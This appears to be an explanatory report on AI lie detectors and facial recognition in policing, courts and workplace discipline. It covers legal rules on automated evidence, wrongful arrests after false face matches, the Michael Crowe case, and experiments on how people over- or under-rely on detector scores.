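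As of April 2025, English courts presumed that a computer had been working properly unless someone produced evidence that it had not, according to *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* (Lawal, Paul and colleagues, 2025). The Post Office relied on that presumption when it used figures from faulty accounting software to prosecute hundreds of people who ran its local branches. The defendants could not prove the fault. Lawal and colleagues want prosecutors to prove that such systems are reliable. For a lie detector, even a correct finding that the software was working properly would give little assurance that its results were accurate, because the text detector was working properly when it flagged 47% of true statements.

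### Support that needs corroboration

Maryland has a corroboration rule for facial recognition, software that compares a photograph of an unknown person with a database and lists the most similar faces. Under a 2024 law, prosecutors generally cannot use a match at trial. According to the Maryland General Assembly's summary, a match can help establish probable cause, the level of suspicion American police need for an arrest or a search, when police seek a warrant or at a preliminary hearing, but only with "additional, independently obtained evidence".

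The Maryland General Assembly's *Senate Bill 182* described the evidence needed in addition to a facial recognition match as evidence "establishing probable cause or a positive identification". Read literally, this means the other evidence must be enough without the match, which makes the match superfluous. On a looser reading, the two need only be enough together, so something trivial might do, such as the suspect owning a dark jacket like the burglar's.

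Police can also easily mistake a repeated error for corroboration. They often follow a face match by showing a witness a photo line-up. The *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), from a lawsuit supported by the American Civil Liberties Union of Florida, explains how this goes wrong when the match is false. The software picks an innocent man because he looks like the culprit. Officers then choose the other photographs for their resemblance to him rather than to the culprit, so he will usually look more like the culprit than anyone else in the line-up. A witness who picks him is responding to the same resemblance that misled the software.

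Detectives can make the same mistake with a deception score by treating their own impression of a nervous suspect, or the result of a second detector trained on the same clips, as independent support for the score.

### Bans on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects, with exceptions that include explicit consent. A separate directive covers the police and bans such decisions unless a law authorises them and provides safeguards.

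European regulators' guidance says the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data, so having someone sign whatever the software produced is not enough. The EU's Court of Justice went further in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that banks decided who got a loan. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it.

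These rulings make it riskier for an officer to sign off on a flag without properly reviewing it, but it is hard to prove that this happened. An officer who approves 98 flags out of 100 may have examined all of them or none. Even a conscientious reviewer can find only a score in the file and decide that it is enough evidence.

The EU's AI Act classes AI that police, migration or asylum authorities use "as polygraphs or similar tools" as high-risk. High-risk systems are legal, but the Act places duties on those who build and use them. Suppliers must manage risks, check the training data for bias, keep technical documentation and logs, and let a person override the output. These duties do not set how much a score may count at trial. Afroze argues that courts should presume a system's output inadmissible if its documentation is missing, but the Act does not require this.

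A lie detector that only generates leads still seems to be high-risk under the Act, though a vendor might argue otherwise. The Act exempts some listed systems that do only preparatory work and do not materially influence a decision, but not systems that profile people. The GDPR's definition of profiling includes automated evaluation of a person's reliability or behaviour, which seems to cover lie detection.

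The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. They will now apply to polygraph-like tools and the other systems on the same list from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Until then, European police can buy an AI lie detector whose maker has met none of these duties, although data-protection law still applies.

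### Why consult a score that a court may not see?

Rules that allow lie-detector scores only as investigative leads create a dilemma, because the court should hear a score if it is informative, and detectives should not consult it if it isn't.

The usual reply is that weak evidence can justify checking an alibi even when it can't justify a conviction. Suppose ten people deny a burglary that one of them committed. Checking an alibi takes two and a half hours, and detectives think finding the burglar is worth 20 hours of their time, so they should check anyone with more than a 12.5% chance of being the burglar. Each suspect starts at 10%. A flag from the text detector raises that to 16%, and a pass lowers it to 4%, so detectives should check only the people it flags, about five of the ten. They will miss the burglar about one time in five. A 16% chance of guilt is still far too low for a conviction.

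The score also adds less by the time of a trial. If the check turned up CCTV footage of the suspect in the shop, the jury can watch the footage. If it turned up nothing, the prosecution has only the flag, and the court would be relying on it with no other evidence to support it.

This reply explains why a prosecutor should not use a flag, but it doesn't justify barring a defendant's favourable score. Barring that score needs another reason, such as the risk that he hid the tests he failed.

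The reply also assumes that leads take little work to check, which may not be true when there are many of them. In the National Research Council's example of screening 10,000 government employees, 1,606 people fail, of whom eight are spies. If each investigation took 40 hours, finding one spy would take about 8,000 hours, or roughly four years of one investigator's time. The more serious assumption is that a false lead does no harm beyond the time spent checking it. That holds if investigators check it quietly, drop it when the facts contradict it, and don't let it affect how they judge the rest of the evidence.

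### The Michael Crowe case

Someone stabbed 12-year-old Stephanie Crowe to death at her home in Escondido, California, in January 1998. Police questioned her 14-year-old brother, Michael, for hours without his parents. An officer tested him with a voice stress analyser, a kind of device that the JASON scientists later dismissed as useless, and detectives told him that he had failed. They also falsely claimed to have physical evidence against him. Michael had no memory of killing his sister, but he eventually accepted that he must have done it. His friend Joshua Treadway gave a detailed confession after similar questioning. The investigation led to the indictment of both boys and another friend, Aaron Houser, according to *Crowe v. County of San Diego* (Rhoades, 2005).

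Shortly before the first trial, DNA tests found Stephanie's blood on a sweatshirt that police had taken the day after the killing from Richard Tuite, a homeless man seen near the house. Prosecutors dropped the charges against the boys, and in 2012 a judge declared them factually innocent. A jury convicted Tuite of manslaughter in 2004, but a court overturned the verdict and a second jury acquitted him in 2013. The boys and their families had sued the detectives and the National Institute for Truth Verification, the company that sold the voice stress device. In *Crowe v. County of San Diego* (2010), the Ninth Circuit let claims over the interrogations proceed, holding that the detectives' conduct was shocking enough to violate the Constitution.

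California, like most states, generally keeps lie-detector results from juries, but its rule could not undo the test's effect on the police interview. Juries find a confession far more persuasive than a test result, and a jury that heard the confession without the result would not know that the test had helped to produce it. A rule allowing the results only as leads would therefore have kept the weak evidence from the jury but not the false confession.

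The voice stress test was only one of several pressures on Michael, so nobody can say whether he would have confessed without it. American law generally allows police to lie to suspects about the evidence, so detectives who had no device could have invented a failed test, and banning lie detectors would not stop that tactic. A California law in force since 2024 addresses it more directly by barring police from using deception when they question minors. But a real test, unlike an invented one, may also convince the detective, who may then press harder when the suspect denies the result.

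Section 30 of the *Offender Management Act 2007* goes further than the American rule because it also excludes what the person says during the test. A similar rule might still not have covered what Michael said when he was questioned afterward. A rule against telling suspects their scores would have addressed the problem more directly.

### Facial recognition matches as leads

Facial recognition provides a larger record, because many American police forces use it under written policies that treat a match only as a lead. In January 2025 the Washington Post found that police had wrongly arrested at least eight people after false matches, according to OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025). Yu and Wessler, of the ACLU, listed 14 by April 2026, and the Florida complaint put the number at 15 in June. FAS's *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits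 of Technical Fixes* gave a lower count of at least nine as of March 2026.

The rise in these counts doesn't show how fast errors are increasing, since some arrests became public years later. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother, in 2021, but her case became public only in 2026. The counts also don't give an error rate, because police seldom have to disclose that they used the software, and an innocent person without a good alibi may never be able to show that the match was wrong. The 15 known errors nationwide may therefore be an undercount, even though they look rare next to the more than 8,000 searches a month that Florida's shared system alone handles.

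The cases show how a lead turns into an arrest. Robert Dillon lives in Fort Myers, Florida, more than 300 miles from the McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach where a man tried to lure a child. He alleges that the software listed him as a possible match to grainy footage and that a witness who had not seen the crime then picked him from a line-up. According to his complaint, the officer didn't tell the judge who issued the warrant that the culprit was supposedly a regular customer, or that licence-plate records did not place Dillon's vehicles in the area. The police department's policy described matches as "strictly investigative leads" but did not specify what officers had to check before seeking an arrest. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

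In July 2025, US marshals arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee over a bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, a city she said she had never visited. She spent more than five months in custody. MPR News (2026) reported that Fargo police at first defended their safeguards, then apologised a week later. In the meantime, the chief had discovered that the facial recognition match came from a neighbouring department's AI software, not the state database. He hadn't known about that search, so he could hardly have enforced limits on it. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) reports that Lipps sued in September 2026, alleging that police had treated the match as probable cause without corroborating it.

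Yu and Wessler write that Maryland police kept the match from the judge when they applied for warrants against Williams, who spent six months in jail. In Cleveland, police searched the home of a murder suspect named Tolbert and found what they believed was the murder weapon. The ACLU of Ohio argues that police concealed their reliance on facial recognition from the judge who approved the search. The trial judge compared the match to a tip from an anonymous informant, which is not enough for a search warrant, and excluded the weapon. The prosecution's appeal was still pending as of December 2025.

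The label "lead" can help police avoid scrutiny. Afroze points to *United States v. Miller* (2021), in which a federal court treated a face match as a lead that a detective had "confirmed" by eye. On that view the match was not evidence, so nobody had to show it was reliable. But the software had picked the face the detective checked, which gave the detective reason to expect a likeness.

### Ban the leads or enforce the limits

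Some people conclude from this record that police should not use such tools at all. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, holds that facial recognition is too dangerous in police hands whether or not it is accurate (Guariglia, 2025, *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*). More than 20 American cities and other jurisdictions have banned police from using it.

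A lead-only rule relies on officers who want to close a case to restrain themselves, and outsiders rarely find out when they don't. Better software wouldn't remove this problem and could make it worse, because officers who see it succeed more often have less reason to check its results.

The reply is that the failures lay in enforcement, because most of these departments had a policy with no required checks and no penalty for ignoring it. Stronger rules now exist. To settle Robert Williams's lawsuit over his 2020 arrest, Detroit agreed to stop seeking arrest warrants based only on a face match and a photo line-up, and Indiana has put a similar rule into law. Detroit accounts for three of the arrests on Yu and Wessler's list, the last in February 2023. The lack of later ones is encouraging but may mean little, because the settlement came only in 2024 and the earlier arrests were years apart.

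Courts have enforced this limit inconsistently. Michigan Public's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* (2025) reports that in September 2025 a judge dismissed the lawsuit of Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police had arrested for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit against a detective proceed. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused, at this stage, to give the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law. The detective denies wrongdoing. If other courts follow, officers who ignore a lead-only policy could be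 personally liable and would have a much stronger reason to obey it.

The argument that police can use a result as a lead is weaker for lie detectors than for facial recognition. A face match can give police a name when they have none, and they can often test it by finding out where the person was. A deception score usually concerns someone they already suspect, so it is more likely to strengthen a suspicion than to open a new line of inquiry. Because the detectors perform poorly on unfamiliar recordings, the suspicion it strengthens will often be mistaken. The best use would be to decide which alibis to check first, with the score hidden from the interviewer and the suspect, recorded in the file, and disclosed to the defence. No police force is known to use the scores this way.

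A ban would also leave detectives relying on their own judgement of who is lying. Detectives in Escondido suspected Michael Crowe before he had taken any lie-detector test, partly because he seemed distant while his family grieved.

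## Whether people keep a score in its place

A rule that a score may only guide a decision depends on how the people who see the score use it. They may rely on it too much because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, or they may give it less weight than its accuracy warrants. Researchers have found both over-reliance and under-reliance in tests of how people use lie detectors, mostly with paid online volunteers.

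### Accusations with and without a detector

Von Schenk and colleagues ran the most informative of these experiments, using their own text detector. They asked 2,040 people to read one short statement each and decide whether it was true or a lie. Participants knew that half of the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the writer a bonus. They earned 50p for a right answer. The detector correctly classified 66.9% of the statements, but the researchers did not tell participants its accuracy.

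The researchers split the participants into four groups of 510. The first had no lie detector, everyone in the second saw the detector's verdict, and people in the third could buy the verdict for 5p. The fourth group got the same offer, but anyone who tried to buy received a refund and no verdict. This let the researchers check whether people who want a lie detector are more inclined to accuse, whatever its verdict.

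Without a detector, participants accused the writer 19% of the time. The rate was 30% when everyone saw the verdict and 32% when people could buy it. Converted into counts, with 255 lies and 255 true statements in every row, the results look like this:

| | Correct accusations | False accusations | Right answers out of 510 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 40 | 58 | 237 |
| Verdict shown to everyone | 94 | 61 | 288 |
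| Verdict on sale | 83 | 79 | 259 |
| Verdict on sale but withheld | 55 | 63 | 247 |
| Detector deciding alone | 206 | 120 | 341 |

The group that always saw the detector's verdict made 54 more correct accusations than the group without a detector, and only three more false ones. Accusations people made on their own judgement were wrong more often than right, so even a detector that flags 47% of true statements as lies made accusations more accurate. It helped that people ignored many of its flags.

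The fear is more justified for the group that could buy the verdict, which made 43 more correct accusations and 21 more false ones. About 31% of that group bought it. Of the 106 buyers who received a "lie" verdict, 90 (85%) made an accusation, compared with 40% of the people who saw a "lie" verdict without asking for it.

People who asked to buy the verdict were not clearly more suspicious by nature than those who didn't. When the researchers withheld the verdict, those who had asked for it accused 28% of the time and the others 21%, a difference that could be due to chance.

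The 40% figure could come from a minority who trusted the software and a majority who ignored it, rather than from everyone half-trusting it. Suppose three people in ten would have chosen to consult it and followed its "lie" verdicts 85% of the time, while the other seven ignored it and accused one writer in five, as people without a detector did. Together they would accuse after about 40% of "lie" verdicts, the observed rate. Von Schenk and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the overall accusation rate. If jurors behaved like these volunteers, a jury of 12 shown a score would contain three or four people who followed it and eight or nine who disregarded it.

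Half of the statements were lies, a higher share than most employers or police forces would meet. If the same accusation rates applied to 1,000 people, 100 of them lying, participants without a detector would accuse 16 liars and 205 truthful people. They would accuse 37 liars and 215 truthful people if everyone saw the verdict, and 33 liars and 279 truthful people if they could choose whether to buy it. People might accuse less often if they knew that lying was rare. If they accused at the same rates, most of the people they accused would be truthful in all three cases, and the optional detector would lead to 74 more false accusations than no detector while catching 17 more liars.

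### People who overrule good advice

Other experiments found that people relied too little on the score. Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020), in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, trained a classifier on statements about people's plans for the coming week. It classified 69% of new statements correctly. The researchers asked 586 people to rate statements on a slider from "certainly truthful" to "certainly deceptive". The slider started in the middle for some participants and at the classifier's estimate for others. Some of those who started at the estimate could move the slider freely, and the rest could move it by at most ten points out of 100.

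People without the classifier were right 50% of the time. People who could freely overrule it were right 51% of the time, so their changes removed nearly all of its benefit. They caught 25% of the lies, compared with 76% for the classifier alone. Most of them moved the slider towards "truthful" whether or not the statement was true. Psychologists call this tendency to believe people the truth bias.

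People did not help with the hard cases either. On the 180 statements where the classifier was least sure, with estimates between 40% and 60%, it was right 62% of the time, and people who were free to overrule it were right 55% of the time. There is little reason to send borderline cases to a human reviewer, as organisations often plan to do, if the reviewer has only the same text to go on.

The people limited to ten points were right 67% of the time. They caught 60% of lies, fewer than the classifier, but wrongly flagged only 26% of true statements, compared with the classifier's 40%. A flag from them was therefore stronger evidence of a lie. They had probably just nudged borderline cases towards "truthful", which has the same effect as raising the classifier's threshold, so the improvement probably didn't depend on human judgement.

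AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well scores separate lies from true statements. It is the probability that a randomly chosen lie has a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen true statement, so 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Moving the threshold doesn't change the AUC, because it depends only on how the scores rank the statements. The classifier's AUC was 0.75 and the limited group's was 0.74, so the people had not become any better at separating lies from truths.

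*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people would trust a detector more if they knew how accurate it was. The 373 participants read accounts of operations, car accidents and missed work deadlines. Beside each account, a slider showed an AI detector's verdict and confidence. Half learned that the detector was 89% accurate, and the other half that it was 54% accurate.

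People moved further from the accurate detector's verdicts as its confidence rose, especially when the verdict was "lie", although the researchers had expected them to follow it most closely when it was confident. On a 100-point scale, people's judgements were on average 19 points closer to "truthful" than the detector's "lie" verdicts, but only five points closer to "deceptive" than its "truthful" verdicts. The accurate detector had an AUC of 0.90 by itself, while people who saw its verdicts reached 0.76. People using the weak detector reached 0.57, which was not a clear improvement on the detector's own 0.54.

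Some of this resistance may come from the slider. A very confident verdict sits at one end, so a participant can move only towards the middle, and someone who shifts from "almost certainly a lie" to "probably a lie" counts as departing from the verdict even though they still agree with it. The fall in AUC is harder to explain this way, because it means people ranked the statements less accurately than the detector had. The AUC doesn't mean they were right 76% of the time, although Loconte and colleagues describe the figures as accuracy in their discussion.

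The detector was also fictitious. The researchers knew which statements were lies and set the verdicts to match the accuracy they had announced. They paid no bonus for correct answers, and an accusation had no consequences for the writer.

In *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors*, Setionago (2026) attributes the result to people not wanting to accuse others of lying. That may be right, but the experiment did not measure that motive. It did find that participants who rated themselves better than the software at spotting lies tended to deviate further from its output.

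These findings broadly fit those of von Schenk and colleagues, where most people who received an unrequested "lie" verdict also resisted it. The strong over-reliance in that experiment appeared among people who had requested a verdict, an option that neither Loconte and colleagues nor Kleinberg and Verschuere offered.

### Whether the software should decide alone

If people make verdicts less accurate when they overrule a detector, requiring a human decision may only add errors. In von Schenk and colleagues' experiment, the participants who saw every verdict were right 288 times out of 510, while the detector alone would have been right 341 times. Loconte and colleagues cite a 2024 review which found that people and AI working together tend to beat either alone when the people are better at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI is better. Unaided people are so poor at detecting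 lies that even a mediocre detector is often better.

But this argument treats all errors as equally bad. The detector alone would have falsely accused 120 writers, while the people who saw its verdicts falsely accused 61. Those people made more errors overall because they missed 161 lies, while the detector would have missed 49.

The choice between them depends on how much worse a false accusation is than a missed lie. The table below adds up the errors, counting each missed lie as 1 and each false accusation as 1, 2 or 10, so a lower total is better. The weight of 10 matches the old legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

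| | False accusation counts as 1 | Counts as 2 | Counts as 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 273 | 331 | 795 |
| Verdict shown to everyone | 222 | 283 | 771 |
| Verdict on sale | 251 | 330 | 962 |
| Detector deciding alone | 169 | 289 | 1,249 |
| Believing everyone | 255 | 255 | 255 |

If a false accusation and a missed lie are equally bad, the detector should decide alone. If a false accusation is twice as bad, people who see the detector's verdict do slightly better than the detector, but believing everyone is better than both. If it is ten times as bad, the detector is the worst option in the table. The detector's accusations were right 63% of the time and those of people who saw its verdicts 61%, so anyone who thinks a false accusation is at least twice as bad as a missed lie should not act on either kind of accusation alone.

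The objection therefore defeats one common reassurance, that a human reviewer makes a weak detector safe. It doesn't justify letting the detector decide.

These experiments also gave people no access to other evidence, which is the main thing a human could contribute. Kleinberg and Verschuere had hoped that readers would notice implausible details, such as a traveller planning to take the London Underground from Stansted Airport, which it doesn't serve. But participants knew almost nothing about the writers' lives and could not look anything up. An investigator can check a train timetable or a door log. People probably add more by finding facts the software never had than by second-guessing its score for the same text.

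### Jurors and professionals

In an experiment closer to a trial, McCabe, Castel and Rhodes (2011), in *The Influence of fMRI Lie Detection Evidence on Juror Decision-Making*, tested 330 potential jurors. According to Jarrett (2011), in *Brain scans could influence jurors more than other forms of evidence*, they were Colorado State University students who read a two-page summary of a murder trial. Some versions included evidence that the defendant had lied, from a brain scan, a polygraph or a thermal image of his face. Of those given the brain-scan evidence, 76% judged him guilty, compared with between 47% and 53% in the groups given the polygraph, the thermal image or no lie-detection evidence.

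When the expert in the summary warned that brain scans were unreliable for this purpose, guilty judgements fell back to about the level of the other versions. This is encouraging for anyone who trusts cross-examination, but the students may have ignored the scan after the warning. If so, and if the scan had some value, they went from giving it too much weight to giving it none. Because the defendant was fictional, the experiment shows that the scan changed opinions but not how much it should have changed them.

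The polygraph and the thermal image made little difference, so these students did not defer to every kind of lie detector. We don't know whether jurors would treat an AI score like the brain scan or like the polygraph. Brain images may not be especially persuasive. *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* (Aono, Yaffe and Kober, 2019) reviews research on mock jurors and concludes that brain images have no particular persuasive power, but it excludes studies of lie detection.

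Jawwaad Johnson, director of the Center for Jury Studies, told Thomson Reuters that people often treat what AI produces as factual. The experiments with text detectors suggest that perhaps a third of people do this and many others do not.

Judges, detectives and managers might follow a detector's verdict more or less often than online volunteers did. The volunteers lost at most a small bonus, read one or a few short texts and had no colleagues to answer to. They leaned towards believing people, accusing one writer in five when they knew that half were lying. A detective who already suspects someone, as the detectives in the Crowe case did, may lean towards disbelief and welcome a "lie" verdict. A manager who pays for a detector to check an employee's statement is more like the buyers, who followed "lie" verdicts 85% of the time, than the people who saw a verdict without asking for one.

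Professionals are unlikely to learn from experience when to overrule the software. Loconte and colleagues cite research in which police officers and other experts were not significantly better than laypeople at detecting lies. Professionals also seldom find out whether a flagged person was truthful, so they may learn very little about a detector's errors even after years of using it.

Studies of professionals using other kinds of software give mixed results. *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2025) summarises several. Recruiters followed AI advice between 53% and 85% of the time, depending on its quality. Restaurant inspectors, who ranked restaurants themselves before seeing an algorithm's ranking, largely ignored it. Giving judges a score for the risk of reoffending changed some sentences but had no net effect on how many people they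 imprisoned or for how long. In a 1999 experiment on a legal task, 79% of participants agreed with a computer system's incorrect opinion.

Studies with volunteers can show that an AI lie-detector score can sway people, and which arrangements make it sway them more or less, but not how often a particular police force or disciplinary panel will follow it. An organisation that wants to know this has to measure it in its own decisions.

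### Telling people how often the detector is wrong

People can't give a score the right weight without knowing how reliable it is, so the most common proposal is to tell them. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) tested this proposal on 545 Americans in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, noting that the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI recommend it.

Participants read transcripts of the game show *To Tell the Truth* and guessed which of the three contestants was telling the truth about their identity. They then saw an AI's guess and could switch to it. The AI was a version of GPT-4 that had picked the right contestant in 56% of 132 transcripts. From these, the researchers assembled sets of five on which the AI had been right once, twice or three times, so its accuracy was 20%, 40% or 60%. A random guess would be right a third of the time. Half of the participants learned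 the AI's accuracy.

Participants who were not told their adviser's record expected it to be right about three times out of five, whichever adviser they had. When the adviser was right only 20% of the time, they switched to its guess on 22% of transcripts, and their accuracy fell five percentage points below that of their own first guesses. Participants who knew its record switched on 14%, and their accuracy did not fall. The adviser that was right 60% of the time, as people expected, raised accuracy by about ten points whether or not they knew its record.

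Disclosure helped most where the software was worse than people assumed, as is likely with lie detectors outside the laboratory. It did not eliminate over-reliance, because people still switched 14% of the time to the judgment of an adviser they knew was worse than a random guess. Participants also learned the adviser's exact record on the five transcripts in front of them, which no court could know. A jury would hear a rate measured on other people in other circumstances.

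The disclosure should give sensitivity and specificity, ideally as counts out of 100 liars and 100 truthful people, because readers can't tell from an accuracy of 67% how many truthful people the detector flags.

Disclosing a detector's accuracy helps only if the figure is right for the people being judged, which is why a detector needs to be validated in the setting where it will be used. Von Schenk and colleagues consider it an advantage of algorithms that developers can test them and have them certified for "above-human accuracy in a specific domain". The draft note to proposed Rule 707 directs judges to ask about validation in similar circumstances. The evidence for this safeguard is that detectors are less accurate on unfamiliar recordings and in unfamiliar countries.

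Above-human accuracy is a low bar. Unaided participants in von Schenk and colleagues' experiment were right 46% of the time, so a detector could be certified as more accurate than humans while flagging half of the truthful people it tested. A limit on false positives would protect the accused better. To show that a detector flags 5% of truthful people, give or take two percentage points, a tester would need about 450 statements known to be true, from people like those the detector will be used on. The detector would need a separate test on non-native speakers.

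### Judging the other evidence first

A score can also change how people see the other evidence. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy tested this with clips from *Golden Balls*, a British game show in which two contestants secretly choose whether to split a prize or steal it. Nearly all contestants say they will split, but 46% steal. An algorithm trained on their faces, voices and words predicted 65.6% of the choices correctly, while viewers predicted 53.5% correctly.

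In a second experiment, 597 people watched 20 clips and estimated the chance that the contestant would steal. For two groups, the researchers flagged four of the clips as "very likely" or "very unlikely" to end in stealing. One group saw each flag before the clip and the other saw it afterwards. Three of the four flags were correct. The average estimates were:

| | Clips flagged "very unlikely" to steal | Clips flagged "very likely" to steal |
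|---|---|---|
| No flags shown | 37% | 44% |
| Flag shown after the clip | 36% | 53% |
| Flag shown before the clip | 27% | 65% |

The clips were the same in each row. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that people who see the flag first look for signs that confirm it, while people who have already formed an opinion weigh the flag against that opinion. People who saw the flag afterwards reported relying mainly on their own judgement.

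Serra-Garcia and Gneezy advise websites to flag deceptive content early so that people take notice, whereas a court would want people to judge the evidence before seeing a score. Early flagging made sense in their study because the flags were right three times in four. On the clips flagged as likely to end in stealing, viewers were right 41% of the time without flags, 47% with the flag afterwards and 61% with the flag first. Judging the evidence before seeing a score therefore weakens the influence of good advice as well as bad.

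That drawback seems acceptable when nobody knows how good the advice is in the case at hand and a false accusation is the worse error. The psychologist Itiel Dror and others have proposed a similar order for forensic examiners, who would record what they see in a crime-scene fingerprint before looking at the suspect's. Here, investigators or panel members would assess the documents, timings and witnesses and write down their view before seeing the score. If they based that view on the suspect's manner, they would be committing themselves to a kind of judgment that people are bad at making.

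Requiring written reasons addresses a related failure, in which someone follows a score without admitting it or even noticing. German criminal courts must already explain their verdicts in writing, and an employer or police force could adopt the same rule for any decision in a case with a score. None of the experiments with lie detectors asked participants to justify their answers, so the effect on over-reliance is untested. People who write their reasons after seeing a flag may also be rationalising, because they already know what to look for. A note they write before seeing the score is more useful, because a reviewer can compare it with the final decision and check whether the score was the only new information that could have changed their mind.

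### Corroboration, records and appeals

Requiring independent corroboration guards against decisions that rest on the score alone. Maryland law requires it for facial recognition, and Andrea Roth has suggested requiring it for some kinds of machine evidence. Von Schenk and colleagues' experiment shows why it is needed, since buyers accused 90 people with only a 5p verdict and a paragraph of text to go on.

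The *Golden Balls* experiment suggests that seeing a red bar first can make a panel member more likely to find an employee's manner evasive. She may then mistake that impression for a second, independent piece of evidence. Corroboration should therefore come from something the score could not have influenced, such as a bank record or a statement a witness gave before anyone ran the detector.

A complete log records every score, who saw it, when, and what they then decided, so no one can report only the convenient result. The EU's AI Act will require logs for polygraph-like tools, and New Mexico's polygraph rule has a similar requirement.

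Logs would also let an organisation detect automation bias among its staff. In von Schenk and colleagues' experiment, people who bought the detector's verdict accused 85% of those it flagged and 6% of those it passed, while people who were shown the verdict without asking accused 40% and 13%. If a company's logs showed its managers following the detector as closely as the buyers did, it would know that the detector was effectively making the decisions, whatever the company's policy was. This could be harmless if the detector were nearly always right, so the company would also need to find out who had been truthful in a sample of cases. No experiment has yet tested whether keeping such records makes people more careful.

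Appeals are meant to catch the errors that other safeguards miss. Where the GDPR allows solely automated decisions by contract or consent, it gives people the right to contest the decision and to have a human intervene. The experiments give no direct evidence on how well appeals correct a detector's errors, but they suggest how appeals could fail. A new panel that sees a red bar at the top of the file is in the same position as the viewers who saw the flag before the clip. Its members would do better to start without the score or the original decision, and to have the power to gather new facts. If they only reread the same statement, they will be attempting a task that the unaided volunteers got right less than half the time.

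## Disciplinary decisions at work and in education

Employers and universities often have to decide cases on little more than an accusation and a denial. They cannot send anyone to prison, so the law requires less proof from them than from a criminal court. Universities in England and Wales generally have to show only that misconduct was more likely than not. When a worker is dismissed for suspected theft, an English employment tribunal asks whether the employer genuinely believed the worker was guilty, on reasonable grounds and after a reasonable investigation, not whether the theft happened. This test dates from a 1978 case against British Home Stores. In most of the United States, a private employer can dismiss someone without proving anything, unless a contract, a union agreement or a statute prevents it.

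The rules of evidence are looser too. No judge decides whether a tool is reliable before the panel sees its output, and the accused often has no lawyer and cannot afford an expert. Yet a care worker dismissed for theft may never work in care again, and an overseas student who is expelled may lose the right to stay in the country.

### Whether a lower standard justifies more weight

A flag from von Schenk and colleagues' text detector, with its likelihood ratio of 1.7, is equally weak evidence in a workplace disciplinary case and in a criminal trial. But it decides more cases at work, where the standard of proof is lower. As in a civil court, a flag can tip the finding if guilt already seemed 37% likely, because it raises that probability to about 50%.

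Some people would let a disciplinary panel count the score as evidence. If wrongly keeping a thief is about as bad as wrongly dismissing an honest worker, the panel should use anything that makes it right more often. It can't search a house or compel witnesses, and without the score it may rely on a manager's untested impression of who seemed dishonest.

But the two mistakes are rarely equally serious, because a wrongly dismissed worker may lose a career, while a firm that keeps a thief may lose some stock. The argument also depends on a known error rate. Suppose the other evidence puts the probability of guilt at 40%. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 1.7 raises it to 53%, which is enough for a finding of misconduct. If the true ratio for this worker is 1, because he is nervous or speaks English as a second language, the probability stays at 40% and he should keep his job. If the ratio is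 3, the probability is 67%. The panel cannot find out which ratio applies, so the case for giving a score more weight fails for current detectors.

### The Employee Polygraph Protection Act

The US Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 prohibits most private employers from using any lie detector test on job applicants or existing staff, according to the *Employee Polygraph Protection Act Regulations* (2017) of the Wage and Hour Division, the part of the US Labor Department that enforces the Act. Government employers are exempt, so the Pentagon can polygraph its own staff.

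The main exception for discipline covers investigations of losses. The federal regulation *Exemption for employers conducting investigations of economic loss or injury* (eCFR) allows an employer investigating a theft or embezzlement to ask an employee to take a polygraph, "but no other type of lie detector test". The employee must have had access to the missing property, and the employer must have a reasonable suspicion that the employee was involved.

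The eCFR's *Restrictions on Polygraph Usage Under Exemptions* bars employers from dismissing, disciplining or refusing to promote an employee because of a polygraph chart, or a refusal to take the test, unless they have "additional supporting evidence". This corroboration rule is weaker than it first appears, because under the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on use of exemptions*, the evidence that entitled the employer to request the test can also serve as the supporting evidence.

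Suppose $2,000 disappears from a safe, four people have keys, and a colleague saw one of them in the office after closing. Those facts may justify giving that employee a polygraph. If he fails, the same facts can support his dismissal, even if the investigation finds nothing more. A manager can reasonably combine the suspicion and the test result once, but might then mistakenly count the suspicion again as new evidence confirming the result.

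Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), admissions also count as supporting evidence, including those an employee makes during or after the test. An employer can therefore tell a frightened worker that he has failed, obtain a confession, and rely on it along with the test result. The English rule for offenders on release, by contrast, keeps such admissions out of any prosecution.

The Act's procedural protections are stronger. The employer must give written notice at least 48 hours before the test, explaining the loss and the grounds for suspicion. The employee may stop the test at any time. Before acting on the result, the employer must interview the employee about it and provide the examiner's written opinion, the questions and the charts. An employer that skips any required step cannot rely on the result, even if it has other evidence.

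### Whether AI tools count as lie detectors

The Act defines a lie detector as a polygraph, a voice stress analyser or "any other similar device" used to give an opinion on a person's honesty. Software that scores a worker's face or voice for deceit seems to fit this definition. If it does, the employer cannot use it even to investigate a theft, because the Act's exception for such investigations covers only polygraphs.

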